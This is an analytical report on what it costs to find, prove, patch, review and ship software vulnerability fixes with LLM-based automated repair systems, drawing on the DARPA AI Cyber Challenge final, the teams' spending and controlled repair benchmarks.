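# The cost of finding and patching a software vulnerability with automated repair systems

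## What a cost per patched vulnerability counts

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something its owners did not intend. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Google's Project Zero team showing that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix one in 2021. Automated repair systems now do part of that work using large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can read and write code. A system that finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help is called a cyber reasoning system. Seven competed in August 2025 in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

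Published prices for an automated repair range from about one cent to more than a hundred dollars. Much of that spread is unrelated to how good the systems are. A price per patch is spending divided by results, and papers differ in which spending and which results they count.

### From search to installation

CVE-2022-1276, a flaw in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language, helps show where the money goes. mruby runs a program in two steps: a compiler translates it into simple instructions, and a virtual machine executes them. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler must pack them into a single list. One condition in the compiler used 14 instead of 13, so in a rare case the compiler left 15 arguments unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as the address of a list and read memory it should not have read.

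Somebody first has to find such a flaw. The older automatic method, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. The searcher pays mostly for cloud machines. In *SoK*, a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) used 8,906 processor-hours to fuzz the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted for the final, and reached 34. They ran the fuzzer only on entry points they knew led to a flaw, so a blind search would cost more. In the newer method, a language model reads the source code, guesses where a flaw might be and tests the guess. The searcher then also pays model fees, which vendors charge by the token, a fragment of text a few letters long. A flaw found at this stage, with no fix available, is a zero-day.

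The next expense is the proof of vulnerability, an input that reproducibly triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program. For mruby, this input made the virtual machine read out of bounds while running with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors. Proving a flaw takes more tokens and machine time, but economising on them can be counterproductive. One flaw in the competition crashed its program only on the second execution, so systems that ran each candidate input once discarded valid proofs.

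Triage is the first stage that requires mainly human labor. Someone has to check whether the reported flaw is real, new and serious before anyone works on a fix. For instance, a program that already requires full administrative rights is not vulnerable merely because it can take privileged actions. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026) estimates that evaluating each report takes hours to days. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic hired professional contractors to validate its model's findings by hand before sending them on. When the finder does not do this, the software's maintainers have to do the work themselves.

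The cost of writing a patch includes model fees for generating the change and machine time for building the program. All seven finalists in the competition used some version of the same loop: diagnose the cause (some systems skipped this), write a change, build the program, run the proof again, and start over if anything fails. In a large project, the build time can matter more than the model fees. Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, allowed its system 30 minutes per vulnerability, and the build alone used most of that on Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code.

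A plausible patch builds, stops the proof of vulnerability and passes the available tests, but it may still be wrong. A correct patch also removes the root cause and leaves intended behaviour unchanged, as judged by review. For the mruby flaw, an automated agent added a check in the virtual machine where the crash occurred. This stopped the crash but left the wrong number in the compiler. A similar operation on another data type could still read out of bounds, and some inputs now silently produced wrong answers. The human developers produced a correct patch by fixing the condition in the compiler.

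Reviewing the patches costs far more than generating them. Zhang and colleagues ran two patching agents on the competition's 63 vulnerabilities and paid $119.53 in model fees for one and $221.69 for the other. Checking the resulting patches by hand took two person-weeks, or about $8,000 of labour at an assumed $100 an hour, compared with $341 in total model fees. Reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's, all of which had passed every automatic check.

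Then the patch goes to the maintainers, who decide whether to accept it. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures* notes that many of them work "in a volunteer capacity", so this stage often takes a lot of time that nobody records as an expense. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer tool curl, lists the work for each report on his blog, daniel.haxx.se: verify the claim, assess its importance, write a patch, work out when the bug entered the code, write an advisory, and correspond with the reporter and the rest of the security team. He was spending almost all his working days on it. A correct patch that maintainers have accepted and shipped is a released fix.

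A released patch protects only the users who install it. In GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022), the last step is for maintainers to notify users and direct them to the new version. Each organisation that runs the software then pays its own staff to test and install it. An official of ARPA-H, the US health research agency that co-sponsored the competition, told reporters that healthcare takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. During that time the flaw is an N-day, meaning that it is public and usually has a fix that many users have not installed.

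### The cost as a fraction

In its general form the price is

*cost per patch = spending counted ÷ results counted.*

The narrowest cost measure in common use counts only model fees. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the technical report on Team Atlanta's system, measures the cost of its patching agents this way. So does *PATCHEVAL* (2025), which gives average prices of roughly one to two cents for several models. The experimenters told those models where the flaw was, so they did not have to search for it.

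The amount that cloud machines add to the cost per patched vulnerability varies widely between systems. According to Zhang and colleagues' spending figures for the competition final, model fees made up 53% of running costs for the team Trail of Bits and 3% for 42-b3yond-6ug, which relied mainly on fuzzing. Counting only model fees would understate the first team's computing costs by about half and the second's by a factor of more than thirty. Staff time and the cost of developing the system are additional. DARPA put the competition's cumulative prizes at more than $29 million. Prizes are a poor measure of what the teams spent on engineering, but they give an idea of the scale of development costs, which running costs exclude.

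The denominator varies just as much. The broadest one is completed tasks, as in the figure of about $152 per task that Carney presented in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, which counts proofs of vulnerability and assessments of bug reports as well as patches. Narrower denominators are plausible patches, correct patches, released fixes and installed fixes, and each is usually a smaller number than the one before.

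Research papers also differ over failed attempts. *Knowledge-Enhanced Agentic Vulnerability Repair* (2026) averages model fees over every case attempted, "regardless of success or failure". *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives an average cost per passing repair. To get from a price per attempt to a price per success, one divides by the success rate:

*cost per plausible patch = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that yield a plausible patch.*

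*Vul4Py* (2026), a test on 100 vulnerabilities in Python code, shows how far the cost per correct patch can exceed the cost per attempt. The agent OpenHands produced 43 plausible patches, 41 of them correct on manual inspection, so its cost per correct patch is about 2.4 times its cost per attempt. The model Claude Sonnet 4, which had one attempt at each vulnerability and could not run the code, produced 5 plausible patches, 4 of them correct, so its cost per correct patch is 25 times its cost per attempt.

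Counting only released fixes can raise the figure much further. By April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic's model had found, partly because Anthropic was still checking and reporting them. At that point, the cost per released fix would have been more than a hundred times the cost per finding.

### Campaign cost and successful-run cost

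Most searches fail, so honestly reported costs can also differ depending on whether they include failed runs. Campaign cost is everything spent on a search, including the runs that found nothing. Successful-run cost includes only the run that produced the result.

Carlini and colleagues report both the total cost of a search and the cost of the run that found the flaw. They ran Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, about a thousand times on the code of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and it found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The runs cost under $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but they write that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

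Calling the flaw a $20,000 discovery would overstate its cost, since the same campaign produced several dozen other findings. Dividing the total among all the findings gives some hundreds of dollars each, but this counts a minor bug the same as the most serious one. The campaign total is the relevant figure for budgeting a search.

### One invented project, seven prices

In an invented example, a company builds a repair system for $40,000 and runs it on one large codebase. Model fees are $1,800 for searching and $200 for writing patches. Cloud machines cost $8,000, and staff time for triage, review and release costs $30,000. The system completes 500 tasks of all kinds, 50 of which produce plausible patches. Reviewers find 25 of these patches correct, maintainers release 20, and after six months most users have installed 10.

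| Spending counted | Results counted | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees for patch writing: $200 | 50 plausible patches | $4 |
| All model fees and cloud machines: $10,000 | 500 completed tasks | $20 |
| All model fees and cloud machines: $10,000 | 50 plausible patches | $200 |
| All model fees and cloud machines: $10,000 | 25 correct patches | $400 |
| The same plus staff: $40,000 | 20 released fixes | $2,000 |
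| The same plus development: $80,000 | 20 released fixes | $4,000 |
| The same plus development: $80,000 | 10 widely installed fixes | $8,000 |

Every row is accurate, but the rows cover different amounts of work. A developer who already has a confirmed bug and a working proof pays $4 for a draft patch, while a funder who starts from nothing pays $4,000 for a fix that ships.

The example also shows the difference between average and marginal cost. Average cost is total spending divided by total results, and marginal cost is the extra spending needed for one more result. If the company runs a second campaign with the same bills and the same number of fixes, it does not pay for development again. The additional 20 fixes cost $2,000 each, and the average over both campaigns drops from $4,000 to $3,000.

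Marginal cost can also rise, because the easy flaws are fixed first. Shen and colleagues gave 11 agents 213 repair tasks, and all 11 failed on the same 67. Success levelled off well before the agents reached the limit of a fivefold budget. A low average cost per patch therefore doesn't indicate what those 67 tasks would cost to solve, since spending more on the same agents didn't solve them.

### Bug bounties as a yardstick

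Organisations often judge these prices against bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. When DARPA announced the competition results, it compared the cost per task with bounties of "hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars" (*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

The comparison is weak because a bounty normally pays only for a report. It doesn't cover triage, or writing, reviewing and releasing the patch. Bounties also change for reasons unrelated to the cost of repair. For example, GitHub cut its public bounties to reduce noise from low-quality reports. It now pays fixed sums, from $250 for a low-severity flaw to $10,000 for a critical one (GitHub, 2026). Until late July 2026, a critical report earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more, and members of an invitation-only tier still get $30,000 or more, according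 to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026).

A few schemes pay for repair as well as discovery. The platform huntr pays maintainers to fix flaws and reporters to find them, according to *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025). The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs, also rewards both. These schemes' payments would make a better benchmark, at least for the stages they cover.

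### The cost-exchange ratio

Whether the cost of a patch is low enough depends on what the attacker spends. The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost of removing a threat divided by the attacker's cost of producing it. A ratio above 1 means the defender spends more than the attacker.

Willison (2026) relays a simple version of the idea from the writer Drew Breunig, that hardening a system requires defenders to spend more tokens discovering exploits than attackers will spend exploiting them. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability to gain something for an attacker. Counting only tokens leaves out most of the defender's later stages. The attacker's costs are also different. An attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit for it, as Epoch AI points out, but doesn't need a maintainer's approval and can skip most of the search when using an N-day. A fall in model prices therefore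 may not help both sides equally.

The ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's also depends on what each cost includes and what it is divided by. Suppose that, in the same invented project, an attacker's whole campaign costs $5,000 per working exploit. If the defender's cost is $4 per plausible patch, the ratio is 0.0008 and defence looks almost free. The ratio rises to 0.8 at $4,000 per released fix and to 1.6 at $8,000 per widely installed fix.

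## The AI Cyber Challenge final: what seven systems spent and fixed

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, seven cyber reasoning systems spent about 143 hours finding and patching flaws in open-source software without human help. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud machines and $50,000 on model fees. DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025. According to the award slides by Carney, who managed the competition, the systems spent a total of $359,000 and patched 43 of the flaws the organisers had planted. That is about $8,300 per patched flaw, but DARPA publicised a figure of $152 per task.

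### How the final worked

Zhang and colleagues reconstruct the rules from the organisers' database and discussions with the teams. For the scored part of the final, the organisers copied 24 open-source projects written in C and Java, including curl and Wireshark, and planted flaws in them. They wrote most of these flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the answers would not be in any language model's training data. The 48 scored challenges contained 63 planted flaws.

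Each challenge was either a full scan or a delta scan. In a full scan, the system received an entire codebase and had 12 hours to find and patch flaws in it. In a delta scan, it also received a recent change to the code and had six hours to find flaws that the change had introduced or exposed. Every scored challenge came with a working build and at least one harness, a small program that feeds inputs into the software under test. The organisers had put considerable engineering effort into preparing projects for the semifinal a year earlier, and the teams' costs in the final don't include this kind of work.

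The organisers also sent out 13 bug reports in SARIF, a standard format for warnings from automated code checkers. Eight were genuine and five were false, and the systems had to tell them apart. That made four ways to score:

| Submission | What it contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change to the code that fixes the flaw | 3 to 6 |
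| Report assessment | A verdict on one of the 13 bug reports | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A statement of which proof, patch and report belong to the same flaw | Up to 7, or down to −7 if any link is wrong |

Proofs, patches and assessments lost value over time, falling to half at the deadline. A fast system that made no mistakes could earn 12 points for a typical flaw: 2 for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for bundling them. If one of the 13 bug reports concerned that flaw, the maximum was 16.

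Wrong submissions reduced a team's whole score for a challenge through a multiplier:

*multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴,*

where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. The penalty is mild until accuracy gets quite low. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%.

Organisers tested each patch against their own proofs of the flaw and those submitted by all seven teams, so a patch that blocked only one crashing input would usually fail. They also ran functional tests. A patch that scored was therefore plausible and had passed harder tests than usual, but it was not necessarily correct, because the competition didn't cover judging whether a patch preserves the program's meaning, according to Zhang and colleagues. A patch could also score without a maintainer accepting it.

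Under the competition's rules, a second patch for the same flaw counted as an error, although a second valid proof of the flaw did not affect a team's accuracy. lkmidas (2025), a member of team 42-b3yond-6ug, recalls in *Two-year Recap* that the final version of this rule arrived after the last rehearsal. Very close to the submission deadline, the team had to build two extra components to filter out duplicate patches.

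### What each team spent

Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the final. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second, and Theori, a company with staff in the United States and South Korea, came third. The other four finalists were three academic teams, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain (Fuzzing Brain), Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug, and one industry team, Lacrosse.

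| Team | Cloud machines | Model fees | Total | Points | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 392.8 | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 219.4 | $181 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 210.7 | $151 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 153.7 | $490 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 135.9 | $425 |
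| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 105.0 | $379 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 9.6 | about $810 |

The spending figures come from Zhang and colleagues, who include Taesoo Kim, the leader of Team Atlanta, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers. Trail of Bits (2025), a rival of Team Atlanta, published the costs per point just after the final, along with spending figures that are nearly identical except for Lacrosse. It gives Lacrosse a total of $7,200 and a cost per point of $751. That total is less than the sum of its components, so the table uses the higher total.

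The seven teams' bills add up to about $356,000, compared with $359,000 on DARPA's slides. Cloud spending is $277,000 in both sources, so the difference lies in model fees, which DARPA lists as $82,000. The teams spent 38% of the $945,000 available to them. Team Atlanta, which spent 87% of its cloud allowance and 59% of its model allowance, was the only team that money might have limited. Five of the other six spent less than a quarter of their model allowance.

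Cloud machines made up 77% of all spending. 42-b3yond-6ug spent heavily on them because, according to lkmidas's description, it ran three kinds of fuzzer on machines with 32 processor cores each and added more machines as tasks arrived. The fuzzers produced so many crashing inputs that further machines had to re-run each one, discard the false alarms and group the rest by flaw. In the first rehearsal, this sorting couldn't keep up with the fuzzers. The system's language model bill was only $1,100 because it used the models for little more than suggesting starting inputs, writing patches and assessing bug reports.

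Theori built its system around language models, and the company says in Theori (2025) that it can produce proofs of vulnerability without fuzzing. As lkmidas understood the design from a podcast interview, conventional code checkers first list suspicious places in the code, of which about 99.99% are false alarms. A small language model then judges each one with a single-token yes or no, which keeps this step cheap. A more capable model investigates the remaining candidates, and about half of those that pass are real. The system runs the long model sessions that write proofs and patches only after this filtering. If a proof fails, the system gives it to fuzzers as a starting point, because it may be wrong by only a byte or two.

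This kind of filtering probably helps explain why Theori had the lowest cost per point. But a model-led system could still have a large cloud bill. Fuzzing Brain, which lkmidas also classes as model-led, spent $63,200 on cloud machines, which was 84% of its total spending and second only to Team Atlanta's cloud bill. Zhang and colleagues found that it did no fuzzing beyond running standard fuzzers in parallel. The cloud bills aren't broken down by component, so it's unclear how much of the $63,200 went to fuzzing.

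Trail of Bits used models only where it thought conventional tools fell short, and avoided the expensive reasoning models. Virtualization Review's *AIxCC Find and Fix Flaws in Software Automatically* (2025) reports that the team optimised for low cost so that open-source projects could afford the system. Its model bill was still the second highest at $21,100, of which $20,600 went to Anthropic. The price per request was moderate, but the system made over 100,000 requests. Trail of Bits saved money mainly on machines, spending a quarter as much on them as Team Atlanta did.

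Team Atlanta used redundant components so that if one failed, another might still finish the job. It ran separate bug-finding systems for C, for Java and for both languages together, and eight patching agents with different designs. With this approach, it spent $263 per point, compared with Theori's $151, but earned almost twice as many points as Theori.

The accuracy multiplier removed 16.3 points from Theori's score and dropped the team from second place to third. Without the penalty, its cost per point would have been about $140. The lower place cost it $1.5 million in prize money, nearly fifty times its running costs in the final. With so much prize money at stake, the teams had little reason to economise on machines, so the table doesn't necessarily show the lowest possible cost of each result.

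### Systems that stopped or misfired

Two of the systems with low bills, Trail of Bits' and Theori's, stopped working before the final ended. They had the two lowest costs per point. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases, and Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues list 54 of the 63 planted flaws as released in the first three phases and nine as released later.

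It's hard to tell whether running the systems longer would have raised or lowered their costs. Six of the nine late flaws were in Wireshark, and an ordinary fuzzer could find most of the Wireshark flaws. But Wireshark takes about eight minutes to build and produces 47 harnesses of 455 megabytes each, which filled disks and memory on some systems.

Other failures were more limited but still distorted the prices:

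- Lacrosse generated more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed.
- Team Atlanta's system was unavailable for every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for reading Office documents, which contained seven planted flaws.
- 42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as the winner but scored only 14.2 points for patches, because of a bug in its patch submission system.
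- Several systems ran the wrong checks. One flaw, an integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d, showed up only under a particular error-detection tool, and only Trail of Bits handled it.

In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode, Kim said that six hours before the deadline Team Atlanta found a very serious fault in its own system, caused by a single line of code. Team Atlanta won the competition, but its system could easily have failed as other teams' systems did.

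These breakdowns matter for the cost evidence because about half of the planted flaws were easy enough for off-the-shelf tools to find or patch under laboratory conditions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied such tools reliably would have placed in the top three. A price per patch from the final covers the whole campaign, including money spent on failed components and on challenges where a system achieved nothing. That is realistic for a first deployment, but a team that fixed its bugs and ran the same system again would probably pay less per patch.

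### What the spending bought

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer missed 22 of these, 14 of them in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the system could read the code change and work out what input would break the new code. Others needed an input in a strict format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, which random mutation almost never produces. The gains appeared across most teams, and Zhang and colleagues attribute them mainly to language models.

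The systems did badly when they had little information about a flaw. Two of the flaws in curl involved chains of cryptographic calculations, and the models kept getting the steps wrong. Apache PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, had six planted flaws reachable through one harness, most of which made the program hang. Once a fuzzer hit the easiest of these, it kept triggering that flaw and couldn't reach the others. No team tried to patch the easy flaw during the search to get past it.

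The systems patched 43 of the 54 flaws they found. In Apache POI, several teams detected planted flaws that none of them managed to fix. An infinite loop, for example, can be hard to patch because it may leave no useful trace of where the program went wrong, so the patching agent has to search for the cause itself.

### The $152 task

Carney's slides give $152 as the cost per "task success" and define a success as a proof, a patch, a report assessment or a bundle. DARPA's news release gives $152 as the average cost per competition task. In the podcast, Kathleen Fisher, who directs DARPA's Information Innovation Office, gives the cost as "$152 per successful task" and calls this very cheap compared with a person's time. None of the three sources explains how DARPA calculated the figure.

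Press reports repeated the comparison with human labour. Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025) says $152 "falls significantly below human labor costs". Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* compares it with the 6 to 40 hours of engineering a vulnerability can require. It describes the tasks accurately, but the comparison is still uneven. The hours cover a whole fix, while a task in the final could involve only assessing someone else's bug report. A single repaired flaw could also count as three successes: the proof, the patch and the bundle that links them.

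The figure doesn't follow from the published totals in any obvious way. If $152 is total spending divided by successes, there must have been about 2,360 successes:

*$359,000 ÷ $152 ≈ 2,360.*

The scores imply far fewer successes. The teams earned 358 points for proofs, at between 1 and 2 points each, so they had roughly 180 to 360 scoring proofs. Estimating patches and assessments the same way, and adding the known number of correct bundles, gives 400 to 700 successes in total. Later data from Zhang and colleagues narrow this range. They counted 590 submissions, excluding duplicates, and their accuracy rates imply that about 431 were correct. Total spending then comes to about $830 per success, more than five times the official figure.

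One possible explanation is that DARPA divided only the model fees:

*$82,000 ÷ $152 ≈ 540.*

Model fees come to $190 for each of the 431 correct submissions and $139 for each of the 590 counted ones, so $152 is the right order of magnitude.

DARPA may instead have divided all spending by a count of successes that included duplicate proofs. The teams made 2,949 submissions, of which 2,519 were proofs, mostly duplicates. Adding the duplicate proofs to the correct submissions gives about 2,700 successes, or roughly $133 each. More than 40% of these successes would then be proofs of a single flaw by Lacrosse, which finished last with 9.6 points.

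Neither calculation produces exactly $152. DARPA's release says that teams "spent about $152 per competition task", which fits total spending better, but it would be odd to count duplicate proofs as completed tasks. DARPA may also have used preliminary counts, since it later revised other figures. These calculations use only published totals, so they don't establish how DARPA reached its figure. The similarity to Theori's $151 per point is probably a coincidence, because DARPA presents its figure as an average over all teams.

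Under either explanation, $152 is not the price of repairing a flaw.

### Prices per patched flaw

A better estimate comes from dividing each team's total spending by the number of its patches that scored. Zhang and colleagues' submission counts and accuracy rates imply the following numbers, which include real flaws as well as planted ones:

| Team | Flaws proven | Patches that scored | Total spending per scoring patch |
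|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | $2,100 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | $7,800 |
| All teams | 203 | 99 | $3,600 |

Several of these counts match independent reports. Trail of Bits says it found 28 vulnerabilities and applied 19 patches. FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* also claims 28, and TechNode Global's *Theori Wins $1.5 Million Prize at DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* reports 34 for Theori. DARPA gave Theori its "Thrifty" award for spending the least per vulnerability patched, which agrees with the last column.

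Dividing all spending by the 43 distinct planted flaws gives $8,300 per flaw, which is higher than most of these prices because seven teams worked on the same flaws. The 99 scoring patches covered only about 55 distinct flaws, planted and real, so the teams fixed the average flaw nearly twice. A company would normally run one system, or combine several without paying for the same repair again, so the top three teams' range of $1,600 to $3,300 per patch is more informative for a company.

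42-b3yond-6ug spent about $970 for each flaw it proved, close to Theori's $940. But it spent eight times as much as Theori for each scoring patch, largely because a single bug in its own submission system kept patches from getting through.

Additional patches may also cost more than the average. Team Atlanta spent $71,500 more than Theori and had 11 more scoring patches, or $6,500 for each extra patch. The comparison is rough because the systems differed in design and Theori's stopped early, but it suggests that someone who wants most of the flaws fixed should budget more per patch than Theori's average.

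Theori's cost falls to about $580 per scoring patch if only model fees count. That is still tens of thousands of times the one or two cents that some models cost per attempt in the PATCHEVAL tests. Those models did not have to search for the flaw, while Theori's system ran through a 143-hour contest with dozens of challenges that might yield nothing.

### Changing counts of planted and real flaws

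DARPA first announced that the final contained 70 planted flaws, but corrected the number to 63 after a further review, according to an editor's note on its news release. The numbers found and patched stayed at 54 and 43, so the success rates rose from 77% to 86% for finding and from 61% to 68% for patching. The cost per patched flaw did not change. DARPA gives no reason for the correction. One possible explanation is that the missing flaws were in the five challenges, out of 53, that went unscored because they had no harnesses.

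The release still understates the teams' results in one place, where it reports that they patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they identified. They patched 80% of the 54 they identified, which is 68% of all 63 planted flaws.

DARPA compares these rates with the semifinal of August 2024, when teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Part of the improvement may reflect bigger budgets. According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup*, semifinal systems had four hours and $100 of model fees per challenge. In the final they had 6 to 12 hours, and each team spent an average of about $220 on model fees per challenge. Teams could also rent as many cloud machines as their allowance covered. A year of better models and more testing surely helped too, but comparing the two rounds doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

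The count of real flaws, those already in the projects before the organisers changed them, has instead risen. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches, all for Java code. The systems wrote three of those patches without a proof. Maintainers had found and patched one of the C flaws in parallel. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 real flaws in 10 projects, with patches for 12. *Hack to the Future*, by Woeste of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, gives 27. The fund handled the reports to maintainers, and the security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27 flaws for it.

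But a reproducible crash is not always a security problem. Woeste reports that code changes had already removed some of the flaws by the time engineers examined them. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, had already found another. According to Apache POI's documentation, users should expect any kind of exception when processing a document, so a crash caused by an exception doesn't count as a vulnerability there. Four of the 25 flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list are in POI. Fourteen of the list's 15 Java flaws make the program run out of memory or overflow its stack, which can matter a great deal in a server but hardly at all in a desktop tool.

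A cost per real vulnerability would be misleading because the same machines searched for planted and real flaws at the same time, so there is no separate bill for the real ones. The $359,000 also leaves out the staff time that Ada Logics, the teams and the organisers spent checking the findings over several rounds of testing.

### Prizes, grants and staff

Running the systems in the final cost little compared with building them. Trail of Bits says that each finalist received $2 million after the semifinal to refine its system over the following year. That is $14 million, or 39 times what the seven systems spent in the final. The three winners then received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. lkmidas quotes a total prize fund of $29.5 million, which leaves $7 million for earlier awards. This would match $1 million for each of the seven small companies that DARPA selected in March 2024.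 Woeste puts the total at $30.5 million.

The teams' staffing gives a better idea of what they spent. Team Atlanta had about 30 people, around half of them PhD students, and Trail of Bits had 8 to 10, according to Virtualization Review. About 15 members of 42-b3yond-6ug worked full-time on the system for the final, and the team also hired a few programmers from industry. At an assumed $100 an hour and 2,000 hours a year each, 15 people would cost $3 million a year. Students are paid much less, so the $2 million grant may have covered most of the cost.

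Testing was another expense. The teams went through three unscored rehearsals before the final. Across the first two, each team could spend up to $40,000 on cloud computing and $20,000 on model fees. That comes to $420,000 for the seven teams, more than they spent in the final. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits to support development. lkmidas describes collecting about 80 old bugs from 40 projects to test on, and restarting the tests nearly every time a colleague changed the code.

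DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million after the final for teams that get their systems into use on critical software. They pay it out $10,000 at a time, up to $200,000 per team. Zhang and colleagues expect adoption to take substantial work, because the systems ran on large cloud clusters and had hundreds of dollars to spend per challenge, while a small open-source project may have one machine and almost no budget.

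The development cost per patch depends on how much people use the systems afterwards. A $2 million grant spread over the 19 patches that Trail of Bits scored in the final comes to about $105,000 per patch, fifty times the running cost of about $2,100. The rules required every finalist to publish its code, so later users don't have to pay for development again. Once the system had produced around 960 patches, the development cost per patch would fall to the running cost.

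## Repairing a known bug: prices and error rates in controlled tests

In a controlled repair test, a system receives a known flaw, usually with a proof of vulnerability, and has to write the patch. This removes most or all of the cost of searching. The remaining model fees are low, with published averages from a fifth of a cent to about $6 per flaw. But many of the patches are wrong, and a person has to identify them. In the one test where researchers recorded that labour, a correct patch from the cheaper agent cost $3.62 in model fees, or about $120 including review at $100 an hour.

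### The repair loop

A repair agent usually starts with a crash report from an error-detection tool such as AddressSanitizer. The report gives the kind of error, the line where it happened and the chain of function calls that led there. The agent uses the report to find the relevant code. Like the competition systems, it then writes a change, builds and tests the program, and tries again if either step fails. Each new attempt uses the error message from the previous failure.

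Diagnosis is difficult because the crash often happens far from the mistake that caused it. *VulnResolver* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two agents to trace a crash back to its cause. One agent collects the relevant code. The other inserts assertions, which are statements that check a condition, such as whether an index is smaller than the length of an array. It then reruns the proof, sees which conditions fail and works backwards from the crash. These two agents used 70% of the system's tokens. Adding them raised the average fee from 3 to 7 cents per flaw and the number of repairs from 39 to 60 out of 80.

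Retries use machine time as well as tokens. Zhang and colleagues, the separate group that studied the AI Cyber Challenge, describe how its finalists reduced both. Team Atlanta and Shellphish reused parts of earlier builds. Team Atlanta and Fuzzing Brain tested each draft patch against a single proof of the vulnerability and ran more proofs only before submission. Lacrosse started with cheaper models and moved on to more expensive ones.

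### A formula for the cost of a correct patch

Suppose a team makes a number of repair attempts. It pays for all of them, including those that produce nothing. It also pays a reviewer to check each plausible patch, because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. Dividing the total by the number of correct patches gives:

*cost per correct patch = (cost per attempt + review cost per plausible patch × share of attempts that are plausible) ÷ share of attempts that are correct.*

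Every wrong patch adds the cost of the attempt, and those that pass the automatic tests also add the cost of a review. An agent that produces more patches that pass the tests can therefore be more expensive than one that produces fewer, if most of the additional patches are wrong. The formula doesn't include the cost of damage from wrong patches that reviewers miss.

### Two agents on 63 competition flaws

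Zhang and colleagues ran two agents, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, on the competition's 63 planted flaws. Claude Code is Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. MultiRetrieval, one of Team Atlanta's eight patching agents, is a minimal agent with a code search tool and prompts written for security work but no separate diagnosis step. Both ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, and received a working proof and a crash report for every flaw.

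Each agent ran three times on each flaw. Claude Code could generate at most three patches per flaw, while MultiRetrieval set its own stopping point. Two reviewers independently checked the plausible patches. A flaw counted as repaired if any of the three runs produced a correct patch.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Total model fees | $119.53 | $221.69 |
| Flaws with a plausible patch | 53 of 63 | 57 of 63 |
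| Flaws with a correct patch | 33 of 63 | 31 of 63 |
| Model fees per flaw attempted | $1.90 | $3.52 |
| Model fees per flaw with a plausible patch | $2.26 | $3.89 |
| Model fees per flaw with a correct patch | $3.62 | $7.15 |

The rejection rates of 37.7% for Claude Code and 45.6% for MultiRetrieval seem to be percentages of flaws, not of individual patches. Claude Code produced plausible patches for 53 flaws, and subtracting the 20 rejections leaves the 33 it repaired. The same subtraction works for MultiRetrieval, with 57 flaws, 26 rejections and 31 repairs.

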